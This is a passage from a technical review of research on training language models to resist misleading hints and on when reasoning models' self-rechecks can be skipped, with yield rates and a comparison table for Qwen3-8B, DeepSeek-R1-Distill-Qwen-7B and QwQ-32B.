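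On a separate set of 1,000 questions, this lowered the yield rate from 35.0% to 16.3% for Qwen3-4B and from 31.5% to 20.6% for Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy did not fall in any of the other three situations. Training Llama only with misleading hints sharply reduced its accuracy with correct hints.

This is the strongest evidence here that a model can resist bad hints and still benefit from good ones. But accuracy with correct hints includes questions the model can already answer alone, so it can stay the same even if the model corrects fewer of its mistakes. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time alone and corrects 80% of its mistakes after a correct hint, giving 94% accuracy. If training raises its accuracy alone to 80%, it can stay at 94% while correcting only 70% of its mistakes. The training also used only questions the model could already solve. A better test would measure how often the model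 corrects its answer after a correct hint on questions it gets wrong alone.

The same test is missing for the removal of a model's source direction, whose effect on correct hints is unknown.

### The price of checking

Checking takes extra computation. Hussain and Nielbo allowed up to 2,048 tokens, or pieces of text, for reasoning before an answer. Without reasoning, answering a multiple-choice question took one token. Verify can add another search. Seirênes moves much of the extra computation to training, where it generates 24 answers per problem instead of eight, plus the two hints. Its designers estimate that skipping problems the model has mastered saves about a third of the training computation.

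Reasoning models already do a lot of checking that has no effect. Long and colleagues found that about a third or more of the steps in reasoning traces reflected on earlier work. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of those reflections rechecked an earlier result. Only about 5% to 15% of rechecks found a mistake, so each correction took roughly 7 to 20 rechecks.

To avoid unnecessary rechecks, Long and colleagues built a store of 10,000 earlier rechecks, labelled by whether they had corrected anything. When a model starts a new recheck, their software finds the 30 most similar cases. If more than 80% of those had corrected nothing, it adds a sentence to the trace stating that the result needs no further checking. The table compares this method with stopping every detected recheck, with results averaged over five sets of maths problems.

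| Model | Accuracy, no intervention | Stop every recheck: accuracy, length | Stop only likely needless rechecks: accuracy, length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6%, −11.4% | 81.4%, −8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2%, −11.0% | 65.8%, −7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2%, −12.7% | 83.5%, −8.9% |

Stopping every recheck lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, so the rare corrections matter. The selective method kept most of the reduction in length and lowered accuracy by at most about one point.

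These problems contained no planted hints, so the models were mostly rechecking their own correct work. Wrong hints would make mistakes more common and rechecks more useful. A system that learned which checks to skip on ordinary problems could skip one that would have caught a bad hint. Long and colleagues did not test this. A developer could reduce the risk by building the store from runs that include wrong hints and by never skipping the first check of a result that came from outside the model.
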